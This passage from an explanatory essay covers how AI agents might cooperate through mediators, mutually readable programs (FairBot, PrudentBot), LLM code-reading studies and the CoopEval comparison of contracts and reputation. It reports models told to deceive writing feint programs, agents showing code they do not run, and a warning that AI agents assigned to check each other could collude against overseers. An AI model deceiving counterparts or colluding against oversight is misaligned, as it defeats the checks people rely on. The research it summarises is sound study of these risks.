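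A mediator that punishes agents for not using it may never attract any. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) tested two mediators in the game Cleanup. One punished any agent that had not delegated to it. Agents never learned to use it, because whenever one delegated, the other usually had not, and both did badly. The other mediator stepped in only if both agents delegated, and otherwise let them play as they would have without it. An agent lost nothing by delegating to it, and agents learned to do so every time.

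The components buyer could use an escrow service as the mediator, which would hold the money until the goods arrive. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a version for AI agents. A third party that both sides trust checks a mathematical proof before it carries out each action an agent requests, so even a malicious agent cannot act outside the agreed terms. The third party can hold the payment until the supplier proves that the work is complete, then release it without asking the customer again. This works best when a computer can check the work, but someone still has to confirm what is inside a crate of components.

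### Programs that read each other

Agents might not need a third party if each could read the other's program before acting. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs that can read each other's code, where neither player could do better by submitting a different program. In the simplest example for the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. The two copies cooperate even if they meet only once. A player that submits a defecting program instead earns 1 rather than 3, because the other program then defects too.

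But cooperating only with exact copies of oneself is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues had already addressed this problem in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) with FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove from the other program's code that the other will cooperate with it. No program can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

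It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet, since each waits for proof about the other. If they tried to simulate each other instead, each would have to simulate the other simulating it, and neither would ever finish. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this. It applies to a formal system that can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", and it implies that such a system can also prove X itself. The argument runs as follows:

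1. Let X be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If there is a proof of X, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates. Both then cooperate, so X is true.
3. The formal system can reproduce step 2, so it can prove that a proof of X would make X true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove X. Both FairBots find a proof and cooperate.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could earn more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring proof that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. No program can exploit PrudentBot, and it cooperates with FairBot and its own copies, but it exploits unconditional cooperators.

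Real programs can only search for proofs up to some maximum length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) used proof-checking software to confirm that a version of FairBot with this limit still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. The paper also studied programs that receive only partial information about each other. In one set of simulations with eight programs, each cooperated only if it assigned at least 80% probability to its opponent being a program it would choose to cooperate with. When the available information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

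Duclaux and colleagues also prove that players gain nothing by reading each other's programs if each can replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but acts differently. The only stable outcome in a single Prisoner's Dilemma is then mutual defection. Their example is an agent that can only test another's behaviour on certain inputs. The components buyer was in this position, since it could not tell from twenty small orders how the supplier would handle a large one.

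Most current AI agents run on neural networks, which have billions of numerical settings instead of readable rules. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that much work remains to get from their toy programs to such networks. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that an agent's owner may modify its code after the inspection, so even a buyer that can read the code needs evidence that the same program will handle its order.

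*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models to read each other's programs approximately, in place of formal proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well models read code, using 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the programs' names hidden, and 84% when random strings replaced nearly all the names in the code. Because the test covered only ten rounds, a program that first defected in the eleventh would have counted as cooperative.

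The researchers then had copies of Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other and revise them over ten rounds. They told some copies to avoid deception, some to deceive when it helped, and others only to maximise their score. The deceptive agents wrote programs with feints but did not earn much more than their opponents. In a simulation of the Prisoner's Dilemma where successful types spread, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable. The agents always saw each other's real code, so the experiment did not test whether they could cope with an opponent that secretly ran different code from the code it showed.

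Transparency can also help agents cooperate against the people overseeing them. Duclaux and colleagues warn that AI agents assigned to check each other's work could use what they know about one another to collude.

### Comparing the mechanisms

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts on the same language models. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The prompts told every model to maximise its own points. The models played four games in every combination, three times each:

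- **Prisoner's Dilemma:** the usual game, with slightly different payoffs.
- **Public goods:** three players decide whether to contribute to a shared fund.
- **Traveler's Dilemma:** two players name a price from $2 to $5, and whoever names the lower price gets a bonus at the other's expense.
- **Trust:** one player decides whether to invest, and the other whether to share the returns.

With repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and saw the last three rounds. With reputation, players had a new partner each round and saw that partner's recent record. For mediators and contracts, each model proposed a design, the players voted, and the winning design applied to the game. The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the payoffs after a simulation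 in which models that scored well gradually replaced the others.

| | All six models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' past partners also shown | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, with only the partner's own record | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
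| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Cooperation dropped sharply when partners changed, even though players could see each other's records and all these mechanisms can in theory support full cooperation. Knowing whom a partner had dealt with did not help, although in theory it should help players judge that partner's past refusals. When partners changed, the models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record yet.

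Contracts worked best overall, but an agent can still lose out under a contract that nobody breaks. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

The models also had trouble designing contracts for the trust game, which is the closest of the four to the buyer's problem. Claude's proposals made cooperation a stable outcome 83% of the time, but the other models' proposals did so only 50% to 67% of the time. In the public goods game, the overall rate was 94%.

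None of the agents had instructions to win trust and then betray it, and the repeated games lasted only five rounds on average, which left little time to do so. Contracts and mediators also had the advantage of perfect enforcement, which no real market can offer.

### Where enforcement fails

A contract cannot cover every possible action. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) observes that human contracts are usually incomplete, partly because writing down every contingency in an enforceable form would cost too much. An agent that plans to defect can look for such gaps before it signs. For example, a supplier could deliver components that meet every listed specification but fail after a month.

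Some breaches are also hard to detect. If the buyer detects a breach with probability q, a supplier who commits one loses only qf on average from a penalty of f. The penalty must therefore be above 2/q to deter a secret cut in quality that would gain the supplier 2 points. If the buyer would notice one such cut in ten, the penalty must be more than 20 points, ten times the supplier's gain. Penalties that large also do serious harm to honest suppliers who are wrongly accused.

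A penalty of 101 points will not deter a supplier that has only 10 to lose. *Agent Contracts* (2026) notes that developers typically create language-model agents for a single task and then discard them, so penalizing the agent has no effect. The penalty has to fall on the owner or on a deposit made in advance. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that this deposit could be computing credits.

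The enforcer may be dishonest too. Suppose an escrow service charges a 1% fee and holds a hundred payments of $100,000 at a time. It earns $100,000 from each batch but could disappear with $10 million. If its discount factor per batch is below 0.99, it would gain more by taking the money than by continuing to collect fees. A long record of honest service is no better evidence of its intentions than the supplier's twenty deliveries were.

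Finally, a betrayal can be worth more than any deposit an agent could provide. Splitting an order reduces the deposit the buyer needs, but some things, such as confidential designs, cannot be split. If the supplier needs the buyer's designs to make the components, it could sell those designs to a competitor for far more than its deposit, and the buyer could not make them secret again.
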